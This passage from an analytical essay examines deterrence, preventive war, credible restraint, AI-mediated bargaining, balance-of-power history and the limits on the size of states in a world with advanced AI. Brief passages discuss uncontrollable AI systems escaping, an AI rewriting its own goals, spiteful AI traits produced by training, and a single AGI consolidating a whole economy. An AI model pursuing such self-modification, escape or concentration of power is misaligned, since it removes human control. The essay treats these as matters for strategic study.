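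Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the argument into three premises, with the United States as the leader and China as the laggard. The first is that China expects an American superintelligence would leave it almost powerless. The second is that China then does enough damage to delay American AI development by at least six months. The third is that the United States backs down instead of risking a world war. Delaney puts the probabilities at about 70%, 60% and 60%, each assuming the earlier premises hold, which gives about 25% overall.

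China might not see the danger in time. Influential people there seem less convinced than their American counterparts that language models will lead to superintelligence, and a sudden breakthrough could surprise them. If AI instead improved over months or years, Chinese intelligence services would probably notice. China might also conclude that its nuclear weapons would still protect it, or that it could copy the American systems quickly enough to avoid falling far behind.

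The possible attacks range from hacking a training run, cutting cables and assassinating researchers to missile strikes and nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere that would burn out electronics across the continent. Delaney considers the milder ones much more likely. But AI development has no obvious point at which to intervene, so the United States could expand its data centres a little at a time and never give China a clear reason to act. Delaney replies that vague threats can still deter. Russia doesn't know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down its aircraft, but it would probably take more risks if it knew that none would.

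The United States might not back down either. It could move its AI projects underground or spread them across many sites, and it might dismiss Chinese threats as bluffs because many of China's past "final warnings" came to little. China could make it easier for the United States to back down by agreeing to limit its own AI development. Sabotaging American projects while continuing to race would probably provoke retaliation.

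Rendall and colleagues also find the risk of preventive war hard to judge. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear power over apparently harmless research. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and an evident intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improved itself, might frighten a rival at least as much. Taiwan makes the danger worse because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and its status is already disputed.

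Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in an AI race: it could lead to war, the country that starts it could lose, and the racers could build systems that no human can control. In principle, rivals could agree to guard against the last danger, because neither wants the other's AI to escape. But a government that thinks losing to its rival would be as bad as losing to a machine may still hurry. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is currently racing to superintelligence, and warn that American talk of a race could persuade it to start.

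Supporters of the malfunction idea claim both that rivals will deter each other in this way and that they should, which Delaney treats as separate claims. The second claim has some odd implications. A government that wanted the threat to work would build its data centres far from cities, where rivals could destroy them without killing many people, and would avoid making them too secure. Someone who feared nuclear war more than American dominance, or who thought China would make poor use of a larger share of the future, could reasonably reject this policy even if the threat were credible.

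For a balance to last in this way, each power must remain able to detect and disrupt its rivals' projects. That is easiest while advanced AI needs huge data centres, which are visible in satellite images and use enormous amounts of electricity. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually allow superintelligence to run on widely available hardware. Sabotage could therefore preserve a balance for some years, but probably not for centuries.

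### How a leader could reassure its rivals

A leading power could also try to convince its rivals that they have nothing to fear. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might credibly promise not to threaten other countries' survival, even if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage. Such a promise would have to hold even after circumstances had changed greatly. Penalties that would restrain the United States today might not restrain it if it dominated the world. Its intentions could also change, because elections bring in new leaders and power may corrupt existing ones.

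In the formal model, conquest is worth *V* to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one. The leader can make a public promise and loses *m* if it breaks it. Even an aggressive leader keeps the promise if *m* is at least as large as *V*. Reputation alone is unlikely to make *m* that large, because a dominant country would not depend much on others' opinions, and its voters might not punish it for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary.

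Spending money to demonstrate good intentions doesn't help in this model. Restrained and aggressive leaders both want to avoid an attack before they finish building their AI, and an aggressive leader gains more from getting through that period. It would therefore spend as much as a restrained leader, and rivals would learn nothing from the spending.

Patell and Guest see more promise in deposits that a leader would lose if it broke its word. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a foreign country and use them remotely, while the host country could seize or destroy them. This would work only if the leader could not take the chips back by force and the deposit remained valuable as the leader's economy grew.

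More speculative measures would remove the ability to attack first. Weapons could contain locks that let them fire only in response to aggression, or military data centres could shut down automatically if their owner struck first. Rivals would have to be sure that no other weapons existed and that nobody could fool the sensors. An AI system that refused to help with conquest would also have to refuse to help build a successor without that restriction.

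The task is easier if rivals are uncertain about the danger. Suppose a rival would lose everything if the leader attacked it later, and would lose 30% of what it values by starting a war now. It thinks there is a 70% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60% chance that the leader would get one if it is possible, and an 80% chance that the leader would then use it against others. That gives the rival a 34% chance of losing everything, so it prefers war now. If reassurance lowers the last estimate from 80% to 60%, the chance of losing everything falls to 25% and the rival prefers to wait.

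Reassurance can prevent a war without preserving a balance, since a world with one dominant but restrained power is still unipolar. Promises could protect a multipolar outcome if they held until rivals caught up, as Patell and Guest suggest they might. Measures that actually removed the leader's ability to conquer others would protect it for longer.

### Whether AI systems would bargain better

Powers that let AI systems negotiate for them might find it easier to share information and keep promises. Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, suggests that AI systems could give rivals copies of themselves to inspect, or jointly build a successor whose goal was to carry out their agreement. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, propose that an AI might rewrite its own goals to bargain better. If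 others could see that it valued keeping a treaty for its own sake, they would have less reason to fear it as it grew stronger. Likewise, if they could see that it valued carrying out its threats, they would be more likely to believe them.

Inspection can also reveal a country's vulnerabilities. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of two countries on the verge of war. One has either a weak or a strong army, and its defences are vulnerable in one of two places. If it admits inspectors to prove that its army is strong, they will also learn where to strike, so it refuses. Its rival believes the army is probably weak and makes a low offer. If the army is strong, war follows.

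DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by making disclosure conditional. Each side chooses a program that can respond to the other's program and reveals that side's secrets only if the other has committed to an agreed outcome. A side that chooses any other program learns nothing and faces punishment. They prove that this can sustain any feasible agreement that gives each side at least as much as it could expect while the others punished it, including agreements that waste nothing on war.

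The proof shows that good agreements can hold, but not that rivals will settle on the same one. It also assumes that the program each side reveals is the one that actually controls its behaviour, which would be hard to verify if a government could overrule its AI or hide a second system. Some early evidence on AI negotiators is also discouraging. DiGiovanni and Clifton cite a 2017 experiment by Lewis and colleagues, in which an agent trained to negotiate by trial and error failed to reach agreement with people more often than one trained to imitate humans.

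Clifton gives several reasons why even very capable AI systems might fight. The first systems able to start a devastating war might not yet be able to inspect one another or design trustworthy successors. Making a system transparent could also take time, and its owner might be afraid to lose that time. These difficulties would be greatest during the early years of rapid AI progress, when power would also be shifting fastest.

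Later systems might be too complex to verify. A whole civilisation's willingness to fight could depend on so many things that rivals could discover it only by simulating its decisions in detail, which would take a lot of resources. They would also have to confirm that they were simulating the real civilisation and not a more peaceful version prepared for them.

Being able to make binding commitments can itself lead to war if two sides make incompatible ones. In the $100 example, where fighting is worth $30 to each side, suppose each must commit to a minimum demand of $60 or $40 before seeing the other's choice, and they split anything left over equally. A side that demands $60 gets it if the other demands $40, but they fight if both demand $60. Demanding $60 is better on average for a side that thinks the other is more likely to demand $40 than $60. If both think so, both demand $60 and they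 go to war.

Clifton suggests that AI systems could agree in advance on a fallback procedure in case their first commitments clash. They could disagree about the fallback too, but each further fallback gives them another chance to avoid fighting. Another proposal is to give an AI a harmless *surrogate goal*, so that rivals threaten something its owners care little about. If a threat fails and the rival carries it out, the owners lose little.

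Some AI systems might also be inclined toward conflict. A spiteful AI counts its rival's losses as gains, and an unforgiving one would rather punish its rival forever than accept less than it demanded. Clifton thinks extreme cases are unlikely, but that milder forms would make other causes of war more dangerous. Training could produce them by accident if developers keep the systems that score best against their opponents, since this rewards harming opponents.

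Better bargaining skills might not steadily reduce the danger, either. Clifton warns that if powers became slightly better at making credible commitments, they could make more threats and then have to carry some out. The partial forms of disclosure and commitment that come first might cause some wars, even if perfect forms could later prevent many.

### What war would cost an AI-run power

The more harm a war would do to both sides, the more they can overestimate their chances of winning and still find a bargain they both prefer to fighting. If the harm to each side would equal 10% of the value of what is in dispute, such a bargain exists as long as their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to no more than 120%. If the harm would equal 1%, the limit is 102%. Less harmful wars would therefore require powers to judge one another's strength much more accurately to reach a bargain.

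AI could reduce what a government loses by going to war. A government that sent machines to fight would lose fewer soldiers and face less opposition at home. An AI system with backups in many places could survive the destruction of any one data centre, whereas a human ruler could be killed in an attack on the capital. If robots could double the number of factories every year, a country that lost half its industry could replace what it lost in a year.

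Fearon measures the costs of war relative to the value of the prize, so these relative costs also fall when more is at stake, as they would if the winner could expect to control a far larger economy than today's.

Other features of an AI-run power would make war more harmful to it. Its chip factories and power stations would be valuable, slow to replace and easy to find. Each backup of the system would give an enemy another copy to steal and study for weaknesses. Most such powers would presumably still have human populations to protect.

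Rapid growth also makes it more dangerous to fall behind countries that stay out of a war. Suppose three equal powers double their economies every year, and two of them fight a war that destroys half of what each has. Both could rebuild within a year, but by then the third would have doubled. It would stay twice as large as either of them for as long as all three kept growing at that rate. In a world of several powers, the prospect of helping a bystander could therefore deter two countries from a war whose losses they would otherwise accept.

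Fearon points out that if both sides dislike risk, a bargaining range exists even when war does no damage. Suppose the value a power places on resources rises with the square root of the amount. It would then accept a guaranteed quarter of the world in place of an even chance of all or nothing, so two such powers could agree on any split between 25% and 75%. An AI that valued each additional unit of resources as much as the last would be indifferent to risk, so two such AIs would avoid war only because of the damage it did.

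AI-run powers might find it harder to limit a war. Goldstein notes that enemies often show restraint over things they both have, such as civilians, cities, borders and prisoners. An AI power without cities or civilians could not offer to spare its enemy's cities in return for the safety of its own. The prospect of unlimited war might deter both sides from starting one, but if deterrence failed, the war would be much worse.

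The costs also depend on how evenly the two sides are matched. Goldstein observes that they shrink as the gap in strength becomes extreme, and compares this to people stepping on anthills. A laggard that can still do serious damage has bargaining power, but loses it if the leader pulls far enough ahead.

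## Whether weaker powers combine against the strongest: theory and history

A power that has fallen behind and can't resist the leader alone may be able to do so with allies. If threatened powers reliably joined forces, a world of several powers could survive large differences in growth, because any power that pulled ahead would face all the others at once. This idea, which political scientists call balance-of-power theory, offers a reason to expect several powers to last even if nobody plans for it. It fits the history of Europe much better than that of the rest of the world.

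### The theory and what it predicts

The best-known version of balance-of-power theory comes from Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979). Waltz assumes that states want to survive and that no higher authority will protect them. When one state becomes strong enough to threaten the rest, they can build up their own strength, perhaps by copying the leader's weapons and methods (internal balancing), or form an alliance (external balancing). Each state resists the strongest for its own safety, and together they stop it from dominating for long, even if none of them values the balance for its own sake.

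*The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) distinguishes the process this theory predicts from the outcome it predicts. The process is that states arm and ally against a potential hegemon. The outcome is that they succeed, so systems usually have several powers and periods of domination are short. States might well resist as Waltz describes and still lose, if they acted too slowly or with too little force.

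Kaufman and colleagues count an alliance as balancing only if it opposes the state that might dominate the whole system. A state that helps this potential hegemon defeat a hated neighbour is doing the opposite of balancing, even if it feels safer afterwards.

### A world of three powers

Emerson Niou, Peter Ordeshook and Gregory Rose gave the theory a mathematical form in *The Balance of Power: Stability in International Systems* (1989). In the basic model, states divide a fixed stock of resources, and any coalition with more than half can take the rest. Each state wants as much as it can get but puts survival first.

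Suppose A has 40 units of resources, B has 35 and C has 25. Any two can destroy the third. A and B might plan to divide C's resources, but the division is safe for both only if A takes 10 and B takes 15, leaving each with exactly 50. If either took more, it would have a majority and could conquer the other.

C can save itself by giving A 10 units, two-fifths of what it has. A then has 50, the most it could safely have reached by attacking, without having to fight. After that nobody has a reason to attack. B has 35 and C has 15, so together they can only match A. Neither will help A attack the other, because one extra unit would give A a majority. A could let B take all of C's resources, but would gain nothing by it.

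In this model, a small power is safe only if its support can give a coalition a majority. If four powers have 40, 30, 25 and 5 units, the smallest cannot do this. Any two of the larger powers have a majority without it, and none of them reaches a majority with it alone. The others can therefore absorb it without endangering themselves. If the shares are 45, 30, 15 and 10, the smallest power can give the largest a majority or help the other two form one, so it is worth keeping as an ally.

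In the three-power example, A already has half of everything, so the stand-off would end as soon as A grew slightly faster than the others. The example also has no good modern parallel. Motin, who studies three-power systems, finds none in the modern era, although many observers now count China, Russia and the United States as the three great powers.

### Why coalitions fail to form

Stopping a leader benefits every threatened power, including those that contribute nothing. Suppose five powers would each lose 30 if the leader came to dominate. Any three could stop it, but each power that joins would lose 10. A power gains by joining only if exactly two others join, because otherwise the coalition succeeds without it or fails anyway. If each of the other four has a 50% chance of joining, the chance that exactly two join is 37.5%. Joining then spares the power an average loss of 11.25, slightly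 more than the 10 it loses by joining. If each of the others has a 70% or 30% chance instead, the average falls to about 8, and the power does better to stay out.

The five could solve this by signing a treaty that named three members, since each of the three would know that the coalition would fail without it. They would first have to agree on which three to name. Kaufman and colleagues expect the leader's neighbours to resist first, because they are in the most danger and can fight from prepared positions. Distant states are more likely to wait and leave resistance to the neighbours.

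Weak states may also side with the leader. If their help wouldn't change the result, resisting only exposes them to revenge, while joining the winner may bring them a share of the gains. Stronger states sometimes do this too. Prussia and Austria both supplied troops for Napoleon's invasion of Russia in 1812. They changed sides only after the invasion had destroyed most of his army, and in October 1813 they helped defeat him at Leipzig.

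States may not know whom to fear until it is too late. In 201 BC Rhodes and Pergamum asked Rome for help against Philip V of Macedon, who was much closer and seemed more dangerous. Rome intervened and defeated Philip, then the Seleucid king Antiochus III. By 146 BC it ruled Macedonia as a province, had destroyed the Greek city of Corinth, and had ended Greek independence.

Internal balancing has its own obstacles. A government that wants a stronger army may need to tax nobles, break up monopolies or promote officials on merit, and the people who would lose from these changes will try to stop them. Rivals can therefore take decades to adopt the leading power's methods, even when those methods are well known.

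### What the historical record shows

Europe provides the best evidence for the theory. *Hegemonic Threats and Great Power Balancing in Europe, 1494/5-2000* (Levy and Thompson, 2002) compares the leading state's share of military power with whether other great powers allied against it, and how many did. Levy and Thompson noted that scholars had rarely tested the theory systematically. They found that coalitions against the leading land power were frequent, and that greater concentrations of power tended to produce larger ones. There were many exceptions, however, and a threatened state could not count on help.

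The pattern was the reverse at sea. Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, find that coalitions against the leading sea power were fewer and smaller when naval power was more concentrated. States allied with the leading sea power more often than against it. Levy and Thompson argue that this was because sea powers mostly wanted access to markets, while a dominant land power threatened its neighbours' territory. This would explain why no great coalition formed against the United States after the Cold War.

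*American power preponderance and the nuclear revolution* (2009) summarises a different explanation for the same fact, from Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth. They argue that potential rivals held back from resisting the United States because geography and the distribution of power discouraged them, not because they liked or feared it. If Levy and Thompson are right, a future leading power that began to threaten other countries' territory would soon face a coalition, but if Brooks and Wohlforth are right, it might not, because a large enough lead makes resistance look hopeless.

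Kaufman and colleagues tested the theory outside modern Europe with eight case studies spanning more than 2,000 years. These include Assyria and its neighbours, the Greek cities facing Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India, China's Warring States, the Americas before and after Columbus, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. They found no general tendency towards balance, and one state after another achieved hegemony. They then compared these cases with a larger set of more than 40 state systems over 7,500 years. *What can history tell us about the future of international relations?* (Oxford University Press, 2019) reports that balanced and unbalanced systems were about equally common. Europe was exceptional because no single power ever dominated it. Most other systems moved towards domination, which sometimes lasted for centuries.

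This counts against the theory, but it doesn't show that domination is permanent. If systems simply alternated between balance and domination, and spent about half the time in each, then periods of domination were on average about as long as periods of balance. Assyria, for example, conquered Babylon and Egypt but later fell to the Babylonians and the Medes in 612 BC.

The totals also depend on definitions. Kaufman and colleagues call a system hierarchical if one state dominates most of it, even if some neighbours remain outside its control. By that rule the Roman world counts as hierarchical, although the Parthian Empire remained outside Roman control. So do China's later relations with Korea, Vietnam and Japan. Chinese emperors mostly left those countries alone in return for tribute and ceremony, so a subordinate state could keep its own government for centuries.

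Wilkinson, in *The Power Configuration Sequence of the Central World System, 1500–700 BC*, uses finer categories. He classifies the Near East at ten-year intervals into one of seven arrangements, from many small states with no great power to a single empire. The most common arrangements were those with more than three great powers and those with one superpower that didn't rule the rest. Egypt, Assyria and the Hittites each seemed close to conquering everyone at some point, but none succeeded in those eight centuries. The evidence is uneven, because much of it consists of kings' boastful inscriptions, and historians disagree about the dates. Even so, the study describes a system of separate powers that lasted longer than modern Europe's has. Assyria came to dominate the region only after the period the study covers.

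Daniel Nexon reviewed four books on balance-of-power theory and concluded, in Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, that the evidence contradicts the theory's strong form. A weaker form might fit the evidence if it keeps Waltz's claims about how states behave but drops his prediction about the result. That form gives much less reason to expect a multipolar order to last. It implies that other powers would resist a leader in AI, but not that they would succeed.

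### Why Qin succeeded and Europe stayed divided

Hui's *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* compares Europe from 1495 to 1815 with China from 656 to 221 BC. Both had frequent wars, territorial states and shifting alliances against whoever was strongest. Yet Qin conquered all its rivals in China, but no state did so in Europe. Hui argues that a capable conqueror can reduce both hostile coalitions and the rising cost of expansion, two obstacles to conquest that Waltz and others treat as laws of nature.

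Qin, on the western edge of the Chinese system, broke up coalitions by attacking its neighbours while courting the states behind them. Ancient Chinese historians report that it bribed ministers in Qi, the easternmost state. Qi stayed out of the fighting while Qin conquered the other five states between 230 and 222 BC. Qi surrendered in 221 BC.

Qin made expansion easier through what Hui calls self-strengthening reforms. It conscripted its own peasants, taxed them directly and promoted officials for ability, so it could draw soldiers and grain from each conquest to support the next. European rulers more often hired mercenaries, borrowed from bankers and sold government posts. These methods raised money quickly but left the rulers with less control over their own states.

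The reforms can't be the whole explanation, because other Chinese states adopted similar ones. *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues, 2023) tests whether geography could account for the difference. Its model divides the world's land into 65,641 hexagons, each about as wide as a two-day walk. Every hexagon starts as an independent state in 1000 BC, and the simulation runs in five-year steps until AD 1500. Wars break out more often in fertile hexagons, and the winner takes the disputed hexagon. Border hexagons can also break away, especially from large states and in rough country.

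The first state wins a war with probability

Y<sub>1</sub> / [(Y<sub>1</sub> + Y<sub>2</sub>)(1 + g)],

where Y<sub>1</sub> and Y<sub>2</sub> are the total farm output of the two states, and *g* measures how difficult the ground is. On easy ground *g* is zero, somebody always wins, and two equal states have even chances. In a hexagon more rugged than nine-tenths of the others, *g* is at least 2. Two equal states then each win at most one war in six, and the rest end with no change.

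Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues ran the simulation 30 times. They measured unification by squaring each state's share of the region's land and adding the results, which gives 1 for a single empire and 0.2 for five equal states. China passed 0.5 after about 1,500 years and approached 1 by the end, when Europe was still at about 0.2. They then removed the geographical differences separately and together.

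| What differs between places | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Terrain, climate and fertility | Unifies early | Stays divided |
| Terrain and climate only | Unifies early | Stays divided |
| Fertility only | Unifies early | Unifies a few centuries later |
| None of these | Unifies at about the same pace as Europe | Unifies at about the same pace as China |

Terrain alone can therefore produce the contrast, but it isn't necessary, because differences in fertility also make China unify first. The location of rough ground matters more than the total amount. China is much more mountainous than Europe, but its mountains are mostly in the south and west, away from the large fertile plain in the north. A state that controlled this plain could overpower the other regions. Europe's mountains and seas separate several productive areas of similar size, including France, Spain, Italy and Britain.

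In the simulation, states never ally against the strongest, yet Europe stays divided. This weakens Europe's value as evidence for balance-of-power theory. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues suspect that adding alliances would strengthen the contrast between Europe and China. Europe had several centres of similar strength that could support a coalition, as they did against Louis XIV and Napoleon. Small states in China had no comparable centre to rally around and did better by submitting to the north. In the third century AD, the southern kingdoms of Wu and Shu held out against Wei only until Wei could draw on the full resources of the northern plain.

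Geography did not guarantee that Europe would be divided or China united. The Roman Empire once ruled most of western Europe, which Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues attribute partly to luck and unusual features of Rome itself. Oxford University Press's summary overstates China's unity when it states that the country never broke up again after 221 BC. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues cite a count in which China was unified for 1,142 of the 2,132 years up to 1911, a little over half.

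### Could a coalition contain a leader in AI?

Beren Millidge argues that an AI stronger than any one rival could still be weaker than several of them together. If four AIs have strengths of 40, 20, 20 and 20, the leader is twice as strong as each of the others, but their combined strength is 60 if they cooperate. Unless the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage early, Millidge expects coalitions to prevent it from winning and a small group of powerful AIs to persist.

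Millidge's main evidence comes from multiplayer strategy games. A player who gets ahead in these games would normally keep growing faster than the rest, so experienced players combine against the front-runner, and the game often settles into two evenly matched blocs. Millidge concedes that this happens more readily in games than in history. Players can talk instantly and mostly want to win, while kings relied on slow messengers and had other goals. AI systems would communicate at least as quickly as players, though their owners might not let them make alliances at that speed.

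The coalition also has to act while it is still stronger than the leader. If the leader begins with 25% of all strength and everyone else is willing to unite, the leader reaches 50% once its strength relative to the others has tripled, which takes about 1.6 doublings.

| Time for the leader's relative strength to double | Time to grow from 25% to 50% of the total |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 16 years |
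| 2 years | 3 years |
| 6 months | 9½ months |
| 1 month | 7 weeks |

The coalition that defeated Nazi Germany took more than two years to assemble after the invasion of Poland in September 1939. The Soviet Union joined only after Germany attacked it, and the United States only after Japan did. A coalition that slow could contain the leader in the first two rows but would be too late in the last two. AI advisers might spot the danger sooner and draft a treaty overnight, but governments would still have to trust one another and produce the weapons.

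Hidden growth would leave rivals less time to combine against the leader. If they estimate the leader's strength every six months, and its strength relative to everyone else's combined doubles every three months, it could go from 25% to 57% of the total between one estimate and the next. Past conquerors had to recruit and train large armies, which neighbours could see. An AI developer could keep its best system private, though its data centres and power stations would be harder to hide.

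Millidge's argument also depends on the coalition's members being able to combine their strengths. They can pool chips, factories and drones, but they may not be able to combine the abilities of their AI models. If a model can't complete an attack at all, as Kimi K3 couldn't in the browser tests, running three times as many copies may not help. The coalition could train a better model on its combined chips, but that would take months and require its members to share their secrets.

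Whether a coalition can hold off the leader also depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage. If conquest is difficult, the coalition can simply protect its members. If it is easy, a leader with 40 could seize one rival's 20 before the others responded, and would then have 60 against their 40.

A leader in AI might not provoke a coalition, because it could behave more like the sea powers in Levy and Thompson's study than like Napoleon, selling useful services everywhere and leaving borders alone. Other countries would have good reasons to trade with it. But if growth can lead to domination without a war, as Davidson argues, this trade could continue until the customers were too weak to oppose it. States have usually reacted to armies on their borders, and they might need to learn to react to a rival's share of world output instead.

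### A winning bloc might split again

Coalitions can also destroy a balance. In Forethought's essay on outgrowing the world, Davidson imagines 100 people who each control an equal share of output. Under superexponential growth, 51 of them could trade only with one another and leave the other 49 economically irrelevant. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the other 25, and so on. Anyone invited to join the first bloc therefore has reason to worry about being excluded from a later one.

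Some blocs may not form if every power foresees that some members would later outgrow the others. Suppose three powers produce 35%, 33% and 32% of world output, and any group with more than half can outgrow the rest. The first two could together outgrow the third, but the first, being larger, would then outgrow the second. The second should therefore refuse to join the first. The smaller partner in any other pair has the same reason to refuse, so all three powers last.

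Four powers with 28%, 25%, 24% and 23% are less secure. The first three can exclude the fourth, and each can expect to survive afterwards because none of the three would then dare to join a pair. Whether fear of the next split protects the powers therefore depends on how many there are. The example assumes that everyone calculates correctly and that no power's share changes for other reasons. A power that expected to grow faster than its partner might accept a pairing that looked unsafe on current figures.

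Davidson gives four replies to the worry that the bloc might split. Members might take the risk, as coup plotters do even though one coup makes later ones more likely. A shared ideology could hold the bloc together, because democracies that had united against dictatorships might not expect a similar reason to turn on each other. Members might use AI to make binding promises never to split. Finally, the bloc might be a single country, whose government could stop half of its economy from breaking away.

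Davidson finds the replies about ideology and government power the most convincing. History offers some support for the reply about ideology. The United States and the Soviet Union became enemies soon after defeating Germany together, while NATO, most of whose members were democracies, outlived the Soviet Union. But NATO's members have never been able to make one another irrelevant by leaving, and the chance to do so would test their shared ideals much harder. The reply about government power is stronger, though it applies only if one country reaches more than half of world output by itself.

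If the replies are right, the winning bloc would stay together and the rest of the world would lose its independence. The result would be unipolar if the bloc had one command, but several powers would remain if its members could still defend themselves against one another.

### What middle powers can do in 2026

Middle powers such as Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Britain, France and India can't match the United States or China in frontier AI. Like the smaller states in the formal model, they have leverage if a larger power needs them to form a majority. The European Union produces about a sixth of world output at market exchange rates. The United States and its allies produce somewhat more than half, so without the EU the group would fall below the threshold in Davidson's argument. European governments therefore have a strong claim to a share of the benefits, and to guarantees against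 exclusion, before they help an American-led bloc outgrow China.

Some middle powers also control parts of the supply chain for AI chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that AI systems use, and Japanese companies supply many of the specialised chemicals. If these countries acted together with Taiwan, they could stop any leader from expanding its chip supply for several years.

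This leverage works slowly. A leader that lost its suppliers would still have all its existing chips. If it had been doubling its stock every year, a complete cut-off would leave it with half its planned number of chips after one year and a quarter after two. A cut-off could therefore prevent a lead from growing over several years, but not over several weeks.

Suppliers have also used their position to help the strongest power. In 2019 the Dutch government, under American pressure, withheld permission for ASML to ship its most advanced machine to China. The Netherlands depends on American protection, and ASML's machines contain American parts, so refusing would have harmed Dutch interests. A middle power acting alone faces the same choice as Prussia and Austria did in 1812. Siding with the leader can make sense for each middle power individually, even if it endangers them all.

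Middle powers would be in a better position if they prepared before a crisis. They could agree to respond together to an export ban against any one of them, which would make it harder for a leader to deal with them separately. They could also pool money and electricity to run good AI systems of their own, starting from open-weight models, which are some months behind the frontier but which no foreign company can withdraw. But a leader will try to replace foreign suppliers, as China is already doing, so the middle powers' leverage will probably shrink with time.

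### Which features of the historical cases carry over

Europe had several productive centres, none of which could overwhelm the others, and this is the feature of Europe most likely to matter for AI-empowered powers. Today the United States leads in AI models and chip design, China has the most factories, and Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and Europe control essential steps in making chips. If one country gathered all of these within its borders, its position would resemble that of a state holding the north Chinese plain, and other countries would have more reason to submit to it than to organise against it. Mountains don't protect a country from hacking or a rival's economic growth, but oceans and nuclear weapons still make it hard to take a rival's productive centre by force.

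Hui's point about the rewards of conquest also applies to AI-empowered powers, and it makes a balance among them look less secure. Qin could keep expanding because its administration turned conquered land into soldiers and grain. A power that captured automated factories might put them to work within weeks, with no population to pacify. Defenders could respond by designing their factories and AI systems to destroy themselves or shut down if captured, which peasant communities could not do with their fields.

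Europe stayed stable partly because powers from its edges or beyond, above all Russia and later the United States, often helped to stop states that threatened to dominate the continent. Even the largest ancient empires had independent states beyond their reach. A contest over AI would involve every major power on Earth from the start, so there would be no outside power to rescue the losing side.

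## What limits the size of a single power

Many of history's largest states fell apart without losing a war to a stronger rival. Alexander the Great's generals divided his empire after he died in 323 BC, and the Soviet Union split into fifteen countries in 1991 while it still had tens of thousands of nuclear weapons. A power that wants to dominate the world therefore has to hold itself together as well as defeat hostile coalitions. Beren Millidge suggests that holding together was the harder task until about the seventeenth century. By then, European states could run large empires with few revolts, and coalitions of rivals became the main check on them. If AI made a state of any size easy to control, then of these two obstacles, only coalitions would remain.

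### Why large states and firms stop growing

A ruler can't oversee a large territory in person and has to rely on officials, who know more about their districts than the ruler and have their own aims. They can pocket taxes, promote relatives and report successes that never happened. Economists call the resulting losses and the expense of inspectors and audits *agency costs*.

These problems tend to grow faster than the organisation. In a small firm or a threatened city, everyone suffers if it fails, so people have reason to cooperate. In a large, secure organisation, an official often gains more by outmanoeuvring colleagues than by working with them. Roman emperors could have more to fear from a successful Roman general than from the Goths. Between 235 and 284, Rome's armies proclaimed and overthrew more than twenty emperors.

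Organisations also lose information as it passes up the hierarchy. Suppose each manager supervises ten people and passes on 90% of what matters. Then 73% reaches the top of an organisation of 1,000 people, which has three layers, and 53% reaches the top of one with a million, which has six. If output is proportional to the number of staff times the share of information that gets through, doubling the staff still raises output by 94%. Such losses reduce the gain from growth but couldn't stop it by themselves.

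The damage is worse when many parts of a plan must all succeed. *Coordination Headwinds*, an essay on large organisations, traces the problem to unclear goals, small misunderstandings and other minor failures that compound from one step to the next. It adds that people usually blame bad management or malice instead.

| Chance that each step succeeds | Whole plan, 10 steps | 50 steps | 500 steps |
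|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | practically nil |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 61% |

This can happen even if nobody in the chain is selfish. Organisations can limit the damage by splitting work into independent pieces and checking each one, but that takes staff and time.

An empire with many provinces is also more likely to face several revolts at once. Suppose each province has a 2% chance of revolting in any year, and the ruler has one army that can put down one revolt a year. With 10 provinces, the chance of two or more revolts in the same year is under 2%. With 50 provinces it is 26%, and with 100 it is 60%. The ruler could raise more armies, but each would need a general, who might use it to seize the throne or secede. In 260 Postumus, a Roman commander on the Rhine, took Gaul and Britain out of the empire, and they stayed out for over a decade.

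*The Fragmentation and Consolidation of International Systems* (Kaufman, 1997) argues that administrative capacity helps determine whether a system consolidates into a few large states or fragments. So do trade, competition for security, and people's sense of which state they belong to. The paper supports this with the history of the ancient Middle East, where conquerors repeatedly built states larger than they could govern.

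Assyria illustrates how better administration can raise the limit. In the eighth century BC its kings replaced many vassal rulers with appointed governors, kept provinces small enough that no governor could easily rebel, and sent messages by relays of riders. Assyria then grew larger than any earlier state in the region. Cases like this can't show exactly how much administration contributed, because conquest also brought in the money that paid for officials. Such cases suggest that good administration isn't enough when subjects would rather be ruled by someone else.

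### The argument that AI removes these limits

Wei Dai argues in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019) that AI would let organisations grow far beyond today's limits. Size is already an advantage in many industries, because a large producer can spread its fixed costs over more sales and a network becomes more useful as more people join. Monopolies in different industries can also gain by merging, since they can then supply one another at cost.

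Suppose one company has a monopoly on chips, which cost 20 each to make. Another has a monopoly on computing services and needs one chip for each unit it sells. Customers will buy 100 − P units at a price of P. If each company maximises its own profit, the first charges 60 for a chip, the second charges 80 for a unit of service, and they sell 20 units and earn 1,200 between them. A merged company would charge 60, sell 40 units and earn 1,600, so both the owners and the customers would be better off.

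According to Dai, firms eventually stop merging because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number. Workers who were all copies of one AGI, loyal to the chief executive, would have no reason to shirk or hide information from one another. On efficiency grounds alone, Dai sees no reason a single AGI shouldn't run a whole economy. Some countries might therefore nationalise all their productive resources, put them under one system and outcompete countries that refused.

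Millidge also argues that AI systems would be easier to coordinate than human organisations. People exchange about one word a second, and words are ambiguous, whereas copies of an AI system could pass their internal states to one another at the speed of computer networks, perhaps terabytes a second. An AI system the size of a large corporation would therefore devote very little of its resources to coordination, and would keep gaining from growth well past the size at which a human organisation stalls.

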